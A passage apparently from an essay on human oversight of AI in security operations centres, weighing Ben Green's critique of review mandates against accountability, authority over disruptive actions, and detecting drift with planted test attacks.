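2. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them.
3. The condition therefore gives little protection, while making faulty algorithms look acceptable.
4. When something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

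Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

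Unreliable oversight can still be useful. An analyst's review may be worth the extra false alarms even if it catches only half of the attacks that the AI missed, provided those attacks are costly enough. But this doesn't justify a general rule requiring review. In the phishing trial, whether review helped depended on which emails analysts checked, how rare attacks were and how much a missed attack cost. That supports Green's demand for evidence about each use.

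Defenders of oversight can also argue that people would do better with training, more time or better tools. Some evidence supports this, such as the university SOC's experience with screenshots of sources, but explanations have made no consistent difference. Requiring careful review also doesn't provide the staff to do it.

The third reply is that Green's evidence concerns government decisions about people, such as bail and welfare. A SOC usually judges activity on machines, and it can plant attacks to test its analysts, which a court can't do with defendants. The first half of Green's proposal is therefore easier to apply to SOCs than to many of the agencies he had in mind. The second half has no obvious equivalent in a private company, although customers, insurers or regulators could ask to see the test results.

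### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

Organisations may have other reasons to want human oversight even when it doesn't make verdicts more accurate. Almost all the evidence from SOCs concerns accuracy or speed, so it neither supports nor refutes most of those reasons.

Accountability is the most common reason for requiring human sign-off. If an AI ignores an intrusion and customers' data leaks, someone should have to explain what happened and put it right. But making an analyst sign off on each verdict achieves little if she has two minutes per alert and no practical way to spot mistakes. As Green warns, it may only give the company someone to blame. It would make more sense to hold a manager responsible for choosing the AI, setting its thresholds and acting on test results, since a manager can change those things.

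Another reason is authority over actions that disrupt the organisation. The decision to disconnect a hospital's server depends on both the chance of an attack and who is entitled to accept an interruption to patients' care. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) propose five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully automatic, set by a task's complexity and risk. They demonstrated the framework only in a simulated environment, so it offers a way to assign authority but no evidence that people will use it well.

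The SOC evidence is relevant to this reason because waiting for approval gives attackers more time. People in a SOC can keep authority without approving each action if they set limits in advance, like those on Microsoft's automatic isolation of devices. Article 14's requirement for a safe way to stop the system serves a similar purpose.

People may also notice drift, where the whole system becomes less reliable because the network, the attackers or the AI has changed. The rapid growth in alerts from companies' own coding agents is one such change. But an analyst who judges alerts one at a time may miss a gradual decline, especially if the AI closes most alerts before she sees them. None of the SOC trials lasted long enough, or planted suitable changes, to test whether analysts notice drift.

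Planted attacks are a more dependable way to detect drift. Suppose a SOC plants 20 attacks a month and investigates whenever the AI misses three or more. If the AI's recall is 97%, the SOC will investigate needlessly in about 2% of months. If recall falls to 80%, the SOC has a 79% chance of noticing in the first month. Software can count the misses, but people still have to choose attacks that resemble current intrusions and work out why the AI starts missing them.
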